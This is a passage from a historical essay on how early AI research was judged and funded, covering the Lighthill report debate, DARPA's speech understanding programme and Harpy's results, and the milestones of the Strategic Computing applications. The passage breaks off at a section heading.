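The report also compares AI with ordinary engineering. A British firm had used conventional control methods to build an automatic landing system for large aircraft, and the authorities had certified it after demanding a failure rate below one in ten million. McCarthy replied that radio signals give such an aircraft its exact position, and that it lands on a straight runway that is certain to be clear. He said AI would be necessary to find a dirt strip by sight and avoid the cows and potholes, and admitted that his field was far from ready to drive a car, which he considered harder still. Lighthill's comparison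 is a good reason to use conventional methods for landing at airports, but it is very little evidence of whether AI was making progress on the harder problem.

Lighthill simply relied on ALPAC to assess machine translation, and considered its conclusion "not shaken by any subsequent developments". ALPAC had judged whether American agencies needed machines to translate Russian, and Lighthill made that judgement part of a case against AI in general.

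Lighthill came closest to a measurement when he discussed chess. He reported that the best programs played like an experienced amateur at an English county club, and that masters beat them easily. Games against people are a fairly good test, because a program's author does not choose the opponent's moves. But Lighthill described only how well programs played at the time, so, like ALPAC, he could not show whether they were improving. McCarthy had bet £250 that programs would do better by 1978, and wrote that he would be disappointed to lose but not extremely surprised.

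Michie complained that Lighthill had visited Edinburgh without asking to see its robot. Lighthill could not have seen the robot's best-known performance, which the Edinburgh group reported only in August 1973, in the SIGART newsletter. After someone tipped a box of toy parts onto a table, the robot sorted out the parts it needed and assembled a toy in about an hour and a half, working unattended with two cameras and one hand. The researchers had first taught the robot to recognise the parts, so this was a demonstration. It was impressive for 1973, but its slowness fit Lighthill's view that robots had little hope of approaching human skill.

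### Did AI have a subject of its own?

McCarthy thought that Lighthill's three categories would make most AI researchers lose contact with him, because none of the categories covered their main scientific work. That work was the study of how to represent information and solve problems, whatever the application and whether or not a brain does the solving. Playing chess, for instance, seems to require looking ahead "whether the apparatus is made of neurons or transistors". Sutherland made much the same objection and proposed that category B should stand for "basic" research. Michie compared robots to wind tunnels. Aerodynamics, rather than the building of wind tunnels, connects aircraft engineering with the study of bird flight, and engineers use the tunnels to test aerodynamic theory. Michie admitted that the corresponding theory of intelligence was still primitive.

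This objection is correct. Lighthill gave no reason for thinking that the general study of intelligence was worthless, and he judged category B mainly by what it contributed to the other two. He also made a mistake about chess that shows what such a study can discover. He assumed that a program's skill lay in its evaluation function, the formula it uses to score a position. McCarthy wrote that the first chess programmers had assumed this too, until experiments showed that programs usually went wrong because they had not examined the right line of play. In the *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), his notes for a televised debate with Lighthill, McCarthy asked whether Lighthill would advocate "doing genetics on elephants", and compared the role of chess in AI to that of the fruit fly in genetics.

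But a field can have a legitimate question and make little progress on it. AI's defenders relied a good deal on by-products such as programming languages when they listed its achievements. Needham, who basically agreed with Lighthill, doubted that AI deserved the credit for many of the underlying ideas. Sutherland had presented it as a "recent insight" that a program cannot finish analysing a sentence's grammar before it starts on the meaning. Needham had first met that idea sixteen years earlier, in work on language and computers, and it was not new then. McCarthy himself considered AI's practical contributions "mostly peripheral" to its central ideas.

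Needham did accept one general result, a theorem by Hart, Nilsson and Raphael. It gives conditions under which a heuristic search will still find the shortest path to its goal. He did not think there were many more general results like it to find.

McCarthy also admitted that much AI research had the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone gets a computer to do something new and publishes a paper announcing it, often without a coherent account of how the program works. A field's progress is hard to judge from such papers, so Lighthill had some excuse for finding the aims of this work "much harder to discern" than those of automation or brain research.

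### Was the explosion news?

McCarthy objected that Lighthill wrote about the combinatorial explosion as though it were a recent disappointment. Researchers had known about it from the beginning, and most of them defined a heuristic as a device for reducing it. Sutherland added that AI would be a dull subject if computers could behave intelligently just by searching at random. He also thought it didn't matter that people supplied the heuristics, because working out how to express human knowledge in a form that a program can use was part of the research.

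They were right about the history, but researchers can know about a problem for decades without solving it. Sutherland conceded that nobody could yet see how to get a program to create its own heuristics. McCarthy regretted that some people had briefly been over-optimistic about general-purpose methods for proving theorems. The two sides therefore did not disagree much about the state of the art in 1972.

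Lighthill expected the combinatorial explosion to defeat any attempt to extend a program like Winograd's from a table top to a much wider range of subjects. Sutherland called his pessimism "almost an act of faith". Who was right depends on how far good heuristics can reduce the number of choices and how often they discard the right one. In the block example, cutting ten choices to three at each step makes a ten-step plan easy to find but leaves a twenty-step plan slow. Researchers could have measured both quantities on real problems of increasing size, but neither Lighthill nor his critics offered such figures.

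Lighthill's short-range forecast held up well. He reported a general view among people who had studied this work that highly general systems, able to learn and to handle a large body of knowledge, were unrealistic in the twentieth century, and none appeared. He also refused to base research decisions on speculation about what might happen after 2000. That rule is defensible for a council with a small budget, but it means he never showed that general AI was impossible, or even a bad long-term investment.

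### The replies on British research

Sutherland made the harshest published judgement of British AI, although he was otherwise defending the field. He found "little first class work on basic AI" in Britain, and thought much of it was about seven years behind the three main American laboratories and showed little sign of catching up. He advised against spending a large sum, such as £1 million, immediately. He recommended instead that the Council send good young researchers to America, try to attract Americans to Britain, buy PDP-10s so that both groups could run American programs, and support any able individuals for five to seven years.

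Michie rejected this assessment and referred readers to a favourable report on his group by Nils Nilsson, an American researcher. Neither Sutherland nor Michie was neutral. Sutherland worked at Sussex, which was competing with Edinburgh for money, and Michie was defending his own department and asking for a PDP-10 computer.

Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who also worked at Edinburgh, mostly supported Lighthill. He believed that AI's main value lay in explaining human thought, and his reply introduced the term "cognitive science" for such research. He also sympathised with Sutherland's idea of basic AI research, so Bushell slightly oversimplifies in describing him as firmly on Lighthill's side. The Council could have read the replies as grounds for supporting basic AI while doubting much of what British groups were doing. Lighthill's published argument made that distinction hard to see because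 it covered AI research worldwide and named no British group.

### The Council's steer

Agar found in the archives that the Council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer on the direction of his apparently independent report. Bushell calls it "quite a strong steer" about what the Council expected him to find, and connects it with worries about the cost of American computers. The best argument for using an outsider was that he would be dispassionate. Flowers had accepted Lighthill's inexperience for that reason, but the steer makes it harder to be sure that Lighthill's opinion was dispassionate. Lighthill had his own reasons for his conclusions, however, so the steer doesn't show that he wrote what the Council wanted to hear.

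Agar traces these judgments to Lighthill's career-long belief that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. Lighthill's 1952 paper founded the study of how moving air generates sound. According to one obituary, he held it back for sixteen months to rewrite it for the designers of aircraft engines. In the early 1960s he told fellow mathematicians that a successful school of applied mathematics must stay close to places where people use its results. Given these views, he was always likely to approve of automation and distrust research on robots that stacked blocks.

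Lighthill's three categories were not entirely original. In a survey of British computing in 1964, Michie had drawn the field as a dumb-bell, with automation at one end, brain research at the other and a question mark on the bar between them. Agar thinks Lighthill's picture is so similar that he must have taken it, directly or indirectly, from Michie's.

Lighthill also cared about Edinburgh more than the published text suggests. In a letter that Agar dates to 1982, Lighthill wrote that his report had greatly helped AI there because it let the university reorganise the work while "Michie moved to the sidelines".

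During the 1973 debate, McCarthy tried to find out how long Lighthill thought a science should have to prove itself. According to McCarthy's *Lessons from the Lighthill Flap* (1990), he pointed out that scientists had studied turbulence, a central problem in Lighthill's own field, for a hundred years without fully understanding it. Lighthill replied that it was time to give up on turbulence too. The BBC left the exchange out of its broadcast, so the story depends on McCarthy's memory. Other researchers kept studying turbulence, and McCarthy judged that they had made considerable advances by 1990.

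## Why did DARPA stop funding speech understanding in 1976 after a system met its targets?

DARPA's Speech Understanding Research programme had targets agreed in advance, which ALPAC and Lighthill had lacked when they judged earlier research. In 1971 a group of scientists specified what a computer should be able to do with spoken English by 1976, and in September 1976 Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy system did it. DARPA ended the programme anyway and did not fund the five-year follow-on it had originally planned. Part of the problem was that the targets specified how many words the computer had to recognise but not how freely people could combine them. But money was already short well before the final tests.

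### From 10,000 words to 1,000

Lawrence Roberts, who ran DARPA's computing office, came up with the programme. According to the National Research Council, he started it against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. John Pierce, who had chaired ALPAC, had published a pessimistic assessment of speech recognition in 1969, which put speech researchers on the defensive.

Roberts wanted a computer that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone. He asked a group of specialists whether they could build one in three years that worked in real time and with noisy input. After a couple of days they told him that they couldn't, but that they had a good chance with five years and more reasonable objectives. Bill Woods of Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), a research firm and one of the contractors, gave this account of the exchange in a talk recorded in Science Applications, Inc.'s *Minutes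 of the Speech Understanding Workshop* (1975).

Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon chaired the group. It cut the vocabulary to 1,000 words and allowed "a highly artificial syntax and highly constrained task", so the computer would only have to understand certain kinds of sentence about one subject. The computer had to handle connected speech, in which words run together without pauses, and get the meaning wrong less than 10 per cent of the time. The group also wrote into its targets that the system should be demonstrable in 1976 "with a moderate chance of success". Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years.

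Some members of the group then built systems for the programme, including Woods at BBN and Raj Reddy, who led the speech research at Carnegie Mellon. They knew the subject as well as anyone, but they also had a reason to choose targets they could reach. The targets were still hard by the standards of 1971, when almost nobody had experience with connected speech.

The value of a successful system was largely a guess. Woods told the workshop that Roberts had relied on intuition that speech would be an enormous improvement over typing. Later experiments supported Roberts's intuition, since people solving problems together finished much faster when they could talk than when they had to write or type.

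### What Harpy did

Reddy, in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* (1977), compared Harpy's results with the 1971 targets. The table gives the main ones.

| Target set in 1971 | Harpy in 1976 |
|---|---|
| Connected speech from many cooperative speakers | Connected speech from three men and two women |
| Quiet room, good microphone | Computer terminal room, close-talking microphone |
| Slight tuning for each speaker | 20 training sentences from each speaker |
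| 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Highly artificial syntax, highly constrained task | Fixed grammar for questions about a collection of documents |
| Under 10% semantic error | 5% |
| About 300 million computer instructions per second of speech | 28 million |

A semantic error was one that left the computer with the wrong request. A program could get a small word wrong in "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", a sentence from the document task, and still pass if it sent the right query to the database.

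Harpy's testers used 184 sentences, so its 5 per cent error rate means about nine mistakes. The margin of error is roughly three percentage points, which keeps the rate under 10 per cent for similar sentences and speakers. The study group had asked for "many" speakers but gave no number, so whether five were enough is a matter of opinion. It had also asked for "graceful interaction" without proposing a way to measure it.

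Bruce Lowerre designed Harpy after comparing two earlier Carnegie Mellon systems, Hearsay-I and Dragon, to find out which of their design choices mattered. He described the result in his 1976 thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system*. Harpy did much of its work before anyone spoke, when a program compiled a single network from the grammar, a pronunciation dictionary and some rules about how neighbouring words run together.

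Suppose the grammar allows six sentences: "please help" followed by "me" or "us", and "please show" followed by "me" or "us" and then "everything" or "something". The compiler draws a map of words on which every route from start to finish is one of these sentences. It then replaces each word with a smaller map of the ways people pronounce it, and adjusts the joins between words. The finished map for the 1,011-word task had 15,000 points and took 13 hours of computer time to build.

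To recognise a sentence, Harpy searched for the route that best matched the sound. It cut the recording into short segments and worked through them in order. At each segment, it extended every remaining route by one step and added to the route's score according to how well that step matched the sound. It then dropped every route whose score was too far below the best. If the permitted gap were 10 points and the best route had 80, Harpy would keep a route with 72 and drop one with 65.

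This method is called *beam search*. It keeps most routes when many have similar scores, which slows the search, and drops nearly all the others when one is well ahead. Harpy typically had to match only about 3 per cent of the points on the map, so it could use a fairly generous gap, which made it less likely to discard the right answer because of one badly pronounced word.

Because of this design, Harpy could recognise only sentences that its grammar allowed. If a speaker said anything else, Harpy would at best return the closest allowed sentence.

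### How hard was the grammar?

The researchers knew early on that sound alone would not be enough. In one experiment, people looked at spectrograms, which are pictures of the frequencies in speech, and tried to write down the sounds. Woods reported that they were wrong about 25 per cent of the time, even though they could hedge by listing several possibilities. In a second experiment a computer looked up which words in the vocabulary fitted their partial descriptions, and the readers used their own sense of which words made a meaningful sentence. They then identified 96 per cent of the words. (Nearly all the remaining mistakes were confusions between "a" and "the".)

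Knowing what a speaker is likely to say therefore makes up for a lot of missing information in the sound, so a programme can make recognition much easier by restricting what the speaker is allowed to say. The usual measure of this restriction is the *branching factor*, the average number of words the grammar allows at each point in a sentence. The number of possible sentences is roughly the branching factor raised to the power of the number of words in the sentence, as with the robot's plans in the combinatorial explosion.

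Harpy's grammar had a branching factor of 33, and the Carnegie Mellon test sentences averaged about seven words, which gives $33^7$, or about 43 billion, possible sentences. If any of the 1,011 words could follow any other, there would be about $10^{21}$, or 25 billion times as many.

The study group set no branching factor, so a team could have used 1,000 words with a grammar that had a factor of 5, which would have allowed only 78,125 seven-word sentences, and claimed to have met the target. Carnegie Mellon's grammar was much harder than that, but an official who read only the 1971 targets could not tell how much harder.

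The branching factor is a crude measure. After the word "Are", the Carnegie Mellon grammar allowed 292 possible next words, but after "Are Reddy" (Reddy was one of the names a user could ask about) it allowed only three. Two steps with 292 and 3 choices give 876 combinations, while two steps with the average of 147.5 choices each would give 21,756. A grammar whose choices are bunched in a few places is therefore easier than one with the same average and evenly spread choices.

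Researchers also had no agreed way of calculating how many words a grammar allowed at each point in a sentence. The builders of Hearsay-II, Carnegie Mellon's other final system, gave a figure of 10 for the 1,011-word grammar, but 40 if they counted only the choices that came up in their test sentences. At seven words, a figure of 10 allows 10 million sentences, and a figure of 40 allows about 160 billion.

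### One vocabulary, two grammars

Hearsay-II was the Carnegie Mellon group's main research effort. Its separate programs for sounds, words, grammar and so on posted their guesses in a shared store, the "blackboard", and built on whichever looked most promising. Its builders wanted Hearsay-II to handle sentences that did not fit a predefined grammar, which Harpy could not do.

Reddy reports that Hearsay-II, tested on about 100 sentences, got 16 per cent of them wrong with the simple grammar that Harpy used and 42 per cent wrong with a more complex grammar. Both grammars used the same 1,011-word vocabulary, but the more complex one had a branching factor of 46 instead of 33, which allows about ten times as many seven-word sentences.

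Those 100 sentences came from the material the group had used to train the system, so they were not a hidden test. The official comparison at the end of the programme used 22 sentences from one man. With the simple grammar, Hearsay-II had a semantic error of 9 per cent, just inside the 10 per cent limit. It got two sentences wrong, and a third mistake would have raised the error to nearly 14 per cent, over the limit.

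In another experiment, with 34 sentences, Hearsay-II had an error rate of 11.8 per cent with a 1,011-word vocabulary and the tight grammar, and 20.6 per cent with a 250-word vocabulary and a looser grammar. The difference is four mistakes against seven, so it may be luck, but anyone judging difficulty by vocabulary size would have expected the opposite result.

The accuracy of the older Hearsay-I, which Carnegie Mellon first demonstrated in 1972, also depended heavily on the task. Its sentence error rate averaged 69 per cent over a wide range of tasks but was only 21 per cent on spoken chess moves, for which the group had trained it carefully. In chess it could also use the position on the board to reject moves that made no sense.

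### Comparing the final systems

Wayne Lea and June Shoup of the Speech Communications Research Laboratory reviewed the programme for DARPA and the armed services. These results are from their 1979 final report.

| System | Task | Branching factor | Test | Semantic error | Million instructions per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy (Carnegie Mellon) | Document retrieval | 33 | 184 sentences, 5 speakers | 5% | 28 |
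| Hearsay-II (Carnegie Mellon) | Document retrieval | 33 and 46 | 22 sentences, 1 speaker | 9% and 26% | 85 |
| HWIM (BBN) | Travel planning | 196 | 124 sentences, 3 speakers | 56% | 500 |
| SDC (System Development Corporation) | Data retrieval | 105 | 54 sentences, 1 speaker | 76% | 92 |

Harpy looks like the clear winner, and on the written targets it was. But HWIM's grammar allowed about 260,000 times as many seven-word sentences as Harpy's. HWIM and the SDC system also had no tuning to individual speakers, whereas each of Carnegie Mellon's speakers had recorded 20 training sentences. (The Carnegie Mellon systems did have to work in a noisier room.)

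Grammar can't fully explain the differences in error rates, because HWIM made fewer errors than the SDC system on what was apparently a harder language. Separating the quality of the systems from the difficulty of their tasks would have required running Harpy on BBN's travel questions or HWIM on Carnegie Mellon's documents, but the final results include no such test. Running Harpy on BBN's questions might also have been difficult, because its network became very large and took a lot of computation to compile as the language became more complex.

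Harpy and Hearsay-II did share a task, and Harpy was more accurate and faster, but this was not a clean comparison of the two designs. Hearsay-II's builders had assembled its final set of components only in August 1976, a month before the demonstration. Harpy's design had settled earlier, and its builders could test and tune it far more because it took little computation to run. HWIM had also gone through major changes late in the programme. The systems therefore performed differently partly because some were more finished than others at the deadline.

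In *Contributions of Speech Science to the Technology of Man-Machine Voice Interactions* (1977), Lea called for testing future systems on a common task, or for a measure of difficulty that would show whether 50 per cent on a hard task was better than 95 per cent on an easy one. The question applied to the programme's own systems, since HWIM had understood 44 per cent of its sentences and Harpy 95 per cent. Lea's laboratory had studied the feasibility of a common task while the programme was running.

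Later accounts have muddled some facts about the tests. The National Research Council's history says Carnegie Mellon demonstrated Harpy and Hearsay-I in 1976, but the second system was Hearsay-II, as two of its builders, Erman and Lesser (1978), confirm in *Tutorial Introduction Retrospective View*. The same history says nobody ever tested the system that SDC developed with the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). That may be true of the complete joint system, but SDC tested its own version on the 54 sentences in the table. SRI ran its part only with a simulated front end, a program that imitated the stage that picks words out of the sound. For example, *Experiments in Speech Understanding System Control* (Paxton, 1976) used 60 simulated utterances to compare search strategies. This research was useful, but it couldn't show how well the system would understand a person.

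### Did the programme succeed?

Reddy thought Harpy had met its targets, and called this one of the few cases in AI research of a five-year prediction coming true "on time and within budget". Lea agreed that Harpy had "substantially met" the goals. Neither was disinterested, since Reddy had led the Carnegie Mellon work and Lea had spent five years on a DARPA speech contract at Sperry Univac before he became a reviewer. But the numbers support them. The study group had openly asked for an artificial syntax and a constrained task, so Carnegie Mellon broke no rule by using them.

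Harpy was also good evidence of progress. It got 3 per cent of words wrong on the 1,011-word task, while Hearsay-I had got 45 per cent wrong on average across its tasks. The tasks were different, so these figures don't give the exact size of the improvement, but even on chess Hearsay-I had got 7 per cent wrong.

The argument against the targets is that they rewarded contractors for choosing a narrow language early and polishing the system, rather than for attempting broader language or longer-range research. Lea thought that BBN and SDC missed the accuracy target partly because they tried to handle a sizeable subset of spoken English and do longer-range research, which left them too little time to test, refine and constrain their systems. Lea also noted that teams left some of the programme's scientific results out of the final systems in the rush to get restricted versions working.

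A Stanford researcher had foreseen this in 1973. He thought the groups had already shown that they could reach the limited goals on time. He wanted DARPA to move on to something close to general English, at the level of a conversation with an eighth-grade pupil, but DARPA kept the 1971 targets.

It was also somewhat unclear what researchers had learned from Harpy's success. In a 1977 conference discussion printed in NASA's *Voice Technology for Interactive Real-Time Command/Control Systems Application* (1977), Lea said that Harpy's builders had tuned it very finely and that Lowerre was still trying to work out what made it succeed phonetically. Jared Wolf of BBN did not think the programme's "very glamorous success numbers" had necessarily discredited the more linguistic approach that his group favoured.

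Both sides have a point, but they are answering different questions. Harpy met the written targets, and it is unfair to call it a failure just because those targets were too easy in one respect. But its 5 per cent error rate did not show that computers could understand ordinary speech. The result applied to five people asking about documents in a fixed grammar, and Hearsay-II made many more errors when its grammar was slightly freer, which was a good reason not to generalize the result much further.

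The National Research Council found that nobody had worked out the full details of the tests at the start, and that controversy followed over how the contractors and DARPA handled them. Some researchers, including research managers at DARPA, came to believe that the programme had missed its objectives. DARPA and the contractors would have had less to disagree about if the study group had set a minimum branching factor, or had given every team the same grammar and the same hidden sentences.

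### Money was already short

The dispute over the tests may not fully explain why DARPA stopped, because funding was already tight ten months before the Harpy demonstration. According to the minutes of a November 1975 workshop, Major David Carlstrom of DARPA told contractors and other government agencies that funding was "reaching a very strained point". He expected the programme to end in another year and thought it would be hard for DARPA to keep paying at the same level. He also said the agency very much wanted to keep the technology moving, and asked what others were planning to spend. The National Research Council's account goes straight from the dispute to the end of the programme, which can give the impression that one caused the other.

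DARPA decided to cut its spending before anyone had seen the final results, so the ease of Harpy's grammar was not the reason. An undisputed success might still have helped Carlstrom find money for a follow-on, perhaps a smaller one, but the case would have been harder to make under George Heilmeier, who had become director since Roberts planned the programme. The surviving evidence doesn't settle how much the dispute mattered. The test results were fairly clearly not the only reason funding stopped, and DARPA does not seem to have waited for a careful assessment of them. Lea and Shoup's laboratory received its contract to review the programme in July 1977, after the programme had ended.

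Speech research suffered less than machine translation had after ALPAC. At the 1977 conference, Commander Mike Curran of the Naval Air Development Center reported that total government and industry funding for voice technology was rising despite the end of DARPA's programme, and that more than a dozen government agencies were supporting such work. He said the money seemed to be moving from basic research towards engineering development. That shift favoured companies making small recognisers for specific jobs over anyone still trying to get a computer to understand general English.

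DARPA resumed large-scale speech research in 1984, and this time its managers and researchers agreed on the evaluation methods beforehand. Some ideas from the 1970s had lasted. In *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, Huang, Baker and Reddy (2014) describe beam search as the most widely used search technique in the field for decades. Two of the three had worked on the Carnegie Mellon systems, but the method spread far beyond Harpy's small grammar. James Baker, who had built the Dragon system at Carnegie Mellon, founded a company of the same name with Janet Baker in 1982. In July 1997 the company released a program that took continuous dictation with a vocabulary of 23,000 words, more than twice the number Roberts had requested 26 years earlier.

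## What happened to the milestones of DARPA's Strategic Computing programme?

DARPA returned to speech recognition in 1984 as part of Strategic Computing, a ten-year programme to build intelligent machines for the armed forces. The programme had targets for chips, processors and AI software, and for three military applications: a driverless vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and planning software for the Navy. DARPA cancelled the vehicle even though it had passed its demonstrations. The pilot's assistant did well in simulations but never went into service. Of the three, only the Navy's software came into regular use.

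### The bargain of 1983

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to fund research on a broad front. He expected better chips to make faster computers possible, and faster computers to run better AI software, which would have military uses that nobody could yet specify. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, didn't think he could sell a "technology base" to Congress, so he wanted applications with deadlines. *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* (Salisbury, 2020) reports that Congress had made the money conditional on concrete objectives and milestones. Worry about Japan's Fifth Generation computer project also helped sell the programme.

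*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) describes how both ideas ended up in one plan. DARPA commissioned the history but later withdrew its support, and Roland and Shiman never got all the records they asked for. Kahn's draft of May 1983 proposed $689 million for a first phase, with only $130.5 million for applications. When Kahn went into hospital that September, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a computer scientist who had just joined the agency, rewrite the draft around the applications. Kahn then agreed to supply the missing dates, on condition that the document named no author. He asked specialists, mostly researchers DARPA already funded, where their fields might be in five or ten years with enough money, and told them to be ambitious but realistic.

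The published plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), reversed Kahn's order. The applications would create a need for better AI software, which would in turn require faster computers, and so on down to the chips. DARPA called this "pull". It also wanted each application to test the technology at a realistic scale, because methods that worked in a laboratory might fail on larger problems. That was a sensible precaution after the 1954 translation demonstration and the block-stacking robots. But DARPA started the applications at about the same time as the research they depended on, so the contractors had to begin with whatever they could buy.

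DARPA estimated that the programme would cost about $600 million over its first five years, but gave yearly figures only for the first three. The table compares those yearly figures with the National Research Council's figures for all federal spending on AI research, in millions of dollars.

| Year | Planned for Strategic Computing | Federal AI research without it | Federal AI research with it |
|---|---|---|---|
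| 1984 | 50 | 56.6 | 105.6 |
| 1985 | 95 | 94.1 | 157.1 |
| 1986 | 150 | 136 | 252 |
| 1987 | Not yet set | 165 | 257 |
| 1988 | Not yet set | 159 | 274 |

By subtraction, the programme added $49 million to AI research in 1984, $116 million in 1986 and $92 million in 1987. It also paid for chips and computer design, so these sums alone don't show that DARPA underspent. But money did become tight. Salisbury reports that Congress cut $47.5 million from DARPA's budget at the end of 1985, and that automatic cuts across the government followed soon after.

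### A fifth on top

The Autonomous Land Vehicle had the most ambitious targets of the three applications. DARPA imagined a reconnaissance vehicle that could plan its own route, travel up to 50 km across country at speeds of up to 60 km/h, avoid obstacles and recognise landmarks. It estimated that the vision system would need 10 to 100 billion computer instructions per second, between 250 and 3,300 times the 30 to 40 million that the most powerful conventional machines managed. The computers also had to take up no more than 15 cubic feet and use less than a kilowatt.

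Clinton Kelly, the DARPA official in charge of the vehicle, and Ronald Ohlander, who managed the AI research, asked experienced vision researchers what schedule would be reasonable. Kelly found their answers far too conservative. He told Roland and Shiman, "I took those numbers and sort of added twenty percent to them." The researchers objected strongly, and the two sides compromised on a schedule that Kelly thought was too easy and the researchers still thought was too hard.

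The final milestones were therefore the result of haggling, not simply the researchers' estimates plus a fifth, as one might conclude from the quotation alone. So they are poor evidence about the state of the field, because a team that missed one might have been doing exactly as well as the researchers had predicted.

In August 1984, DARPA awarded the main contract, worth $10.6 million over 42 months, to the aerospace company Martin Marietta. It chose an aerospace company for its experience in assembling large systems, and expected universities to supply the newest AI. One bidder seems to have focused on management in response. In *Three Anecdotes from the DARPA Autonomous Land Vehicle Project*, Shapiro recalls being called in at the last minute to improve a 300-page proposal that left out any technical approach.

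### The vehicle's demonstrations

Martin Marietta built a fibreglass box on eight wheels, nine feet wide and ten feet high, with a video camera at the front. For the first demonstration, a program looked for the edges of the road in each picture, calculated the midpoints between them and placed these on a three-dimensional grid. A second program compared the grid with earlier ones to check whether it was believable. If it was, this second program estimated a path along the points, and a third program steered. If it wasn't, the vehicle continued on a path worked out from stored data.

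DARPA let the vehicle drive blind in this way for up to a quarter of the course. It drove 870 of the 1,016 metres (86 per cent) under visual control. The table shows how the demonstrations progressed. The speeds for November 1985 are the required ones.

| Demonstration | Course | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | 1,016 m of mostly straight paved road | 3.5 km/h on average |
| November 1985 | Straight road, a sharp curve and a T-junction, then back again, with no blind driving | Up to 10 km/h; 3 km/h on the curve |
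| 1986 | 10 km track with intersections and some obstacles | 20 km/h (date uncertain) |
| November 1987 | Road with plastic dustbins as obstacles | 20 km/h at most, 14 km/h on average; up to 8 km/h around the bins |

The 1986 entry comes from the Good Science Project's history of the three applications, which relies heavily on Roland and Shiman. The entry may be dated a year too early, because Roland and Shiman say only that the June 1986 demonstration went very well, and they give 20 km/h as the top speed required in November 1987.

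The vehicle was clearly improving, and the National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) credits the project with the next major advance in autonomous outdoor driving. But the yearly results made the improvement look more general than it was. The vision system behaved differently from month to month and even from one test to the next. Shadows, patches of new asphalt, dirt tracked onto the road by heavy vehicles, and low autumn sunlight glittering on pebbles in the road surface all confused it. No single method of finding the road worked everywhere. One early method assumed that the road was perfectly flat, which made it fast but useless on hills. A subcontractor's obstacle-avoidance program worked on roads but not in a parking lot.

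In the two months before the June 1986 demonstration, Martin Marietta's engineers ran more than 400 tests, including 60 runs over the whole track. DARPA would have learned much more from the proportion of those 60 runs that the vehicle completed, broken down by weather and time of day, than from one good run on the chosen day.

The demonstrations also came to dominate the project. DARPA had added the first one, in May 1985, six months ahead of the original schedule, perhaps to have something to show at congressional budget hearings. From that December, it also required a yearly preview of the technology. Kelly invited the press to watch the vehicle drive. Martin Marietta's engineers could not risk a public failure, so they chose proven components and worked on whatever the next demonstration required.

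University researchers were supposed to try out their vision programs on the vehicle, but the engineers had little time to help them. The vehicle was near Denver, far from most of the universities, and its computers did not run the operating system that academics used. Martin Marietta also had to neglect research that was best done slowly, such as finding better ways to divide a picture into its parts, because the speed targets required a faster vehicle each year.

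In the summer of 1987 the vehicle came much closer to the original goal, when a visiting team from Hughes, another contractor, had it drive across open country. It chose its own route around gullies, bushes and rocks, using only a digital map and its sensors. This was a test of Hughes's software, not an official demonstration.

DARPA brought in a panel of officials and researchers on 6 November 1987, the day after that year's successful demonstration. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised Martin Marietta's efforts but called the programme "too much demo-driven". He said the company spent much of its time "shopping" for existing techniques to put together for a show. DARPA quietly dropped the milestones and kept the vehicle as a test bed for researchers, few of whom wanted to use it. The first phase had cost more than $13 million, and the test bed alone would cost another $3–4 million a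 year. The Army, the intended customer, had never had a requirement for a robot vehicle. One officer complained that the vehicle was huge, slow and painted white, and would make too easy a target. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988, days after Kelly left the agency.

### The pilot's assistant

The Air Force took much more interest in its application, the Pilot's Associate. This was to be five *expert systems*, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. The systems would plan the mission, monitor the aircraft, assess threats, suggest tactics and communicate with the pilot. DARPA thought monitoring the basic flight systems alone might take several thousand rules, and that the computer would have to process them perhaps 100 times faster than existing technology allowed.

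The contract had fewer numerical targets. An Air Force scientist told Roland and Shiman that the statement of work became "an almost philosophical document" instead of a list of functions and performance levels. He thought the freedom was worth the risk. It may have been, but it left less to check at the end.

In February 1986 DARPA awarded $13.2 million to a team under Lockheed and $8.8 million to one under McDonnell Aircraft. Both companies paid half the cost of their own team's work because they hoped it would help them win the contract for the next fighter aircraft.

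Lockheed demonstrated its system in a simulated cockpit in March 1988. The program identified and dealt with a stuck fuel valve, replanned when the mission changed, advised the pilot on evasive action and released flares. It needed 180 minutes of computing for 30 minutes of flight, so it was six times too slow. According to the Good Science Project, nobody regarded this as behind schedule. Much of the software was not yet running on the fastest machines available, and the planners expected new parallel computers to provide the remaining speedup by about 1990. A second demonstration, in November 1989, added some reasoning from imperfect sensor data. By then the Air Force wanted a version that could help fly missions within about three years.

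The project ended around 1991, partly because the system was too slow. It also could not recognise certain manoeuvres or accurately predict where the aircraft would end up after them. Its expert systems had separate objectives and sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice, which Lockheed tried to fix by having the software infer what the pilot was trying to do. The March 1988 simulation had measured the speed problem precisely, but a faster computer would not have solved the recognition problem, because the system lacked a method for recognising those manoeuvres.

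Two Air Force managers, Sheila Banks and Carl Lizza, wrote in 1991 that the programme "often needed nonexistent technology to implement the design". They didn't consider this a failure, since one of its purposes was to expose gaps in the technology.

### Fleet planning at Pearl Harbor

The Navy's application had two main parts, one for ships and one for the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor. The headquarters part was to have five expert systems. The first, FRESH, kept track of which ships were ready for duty and helped staff decide where to send them.

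DARPA and the Navy set up a test room close to the operational headquarters and gave it the same data, with safeguards to keep the software from affecting real operations. The room was complete in March 1986, and the developers installed the first version of FRESH in June and demonstrated it two months later. Officers could type questions to it in ordinary Navy English. Experienced officers used each version under working conditions and told the developers what was wrong with it.

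By 1987 the system took 90 minutes to do tasks that usually took the staff 15 hours, and the Navy was routinely using it to monitor its ships in the Pacific. This tenfold saving is better evidence than any of the vehicle's demonstrations because it came from the people who did the job, in their own workplace. It does not show whether the resulting decisions were better, and it concerns only the first of the five planned systems. Work on the second began in August 1987, nearly a year late, and work on the other three did not start until 1988.

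The shipboard version went onto the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson* in early 1986. It was too slow to keep up with events, but exercises that May convinced the Navy it was useful, and it went on a six-month tour with the ship. Its developers at Carnegie Mellon did not have security clearances, and some did not want them, so they built the system with made-up data. Twice a year they sent a new version to a Navy laboratory, which added the real information and removed it before sending the system back.

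### Why the Navy's software survived

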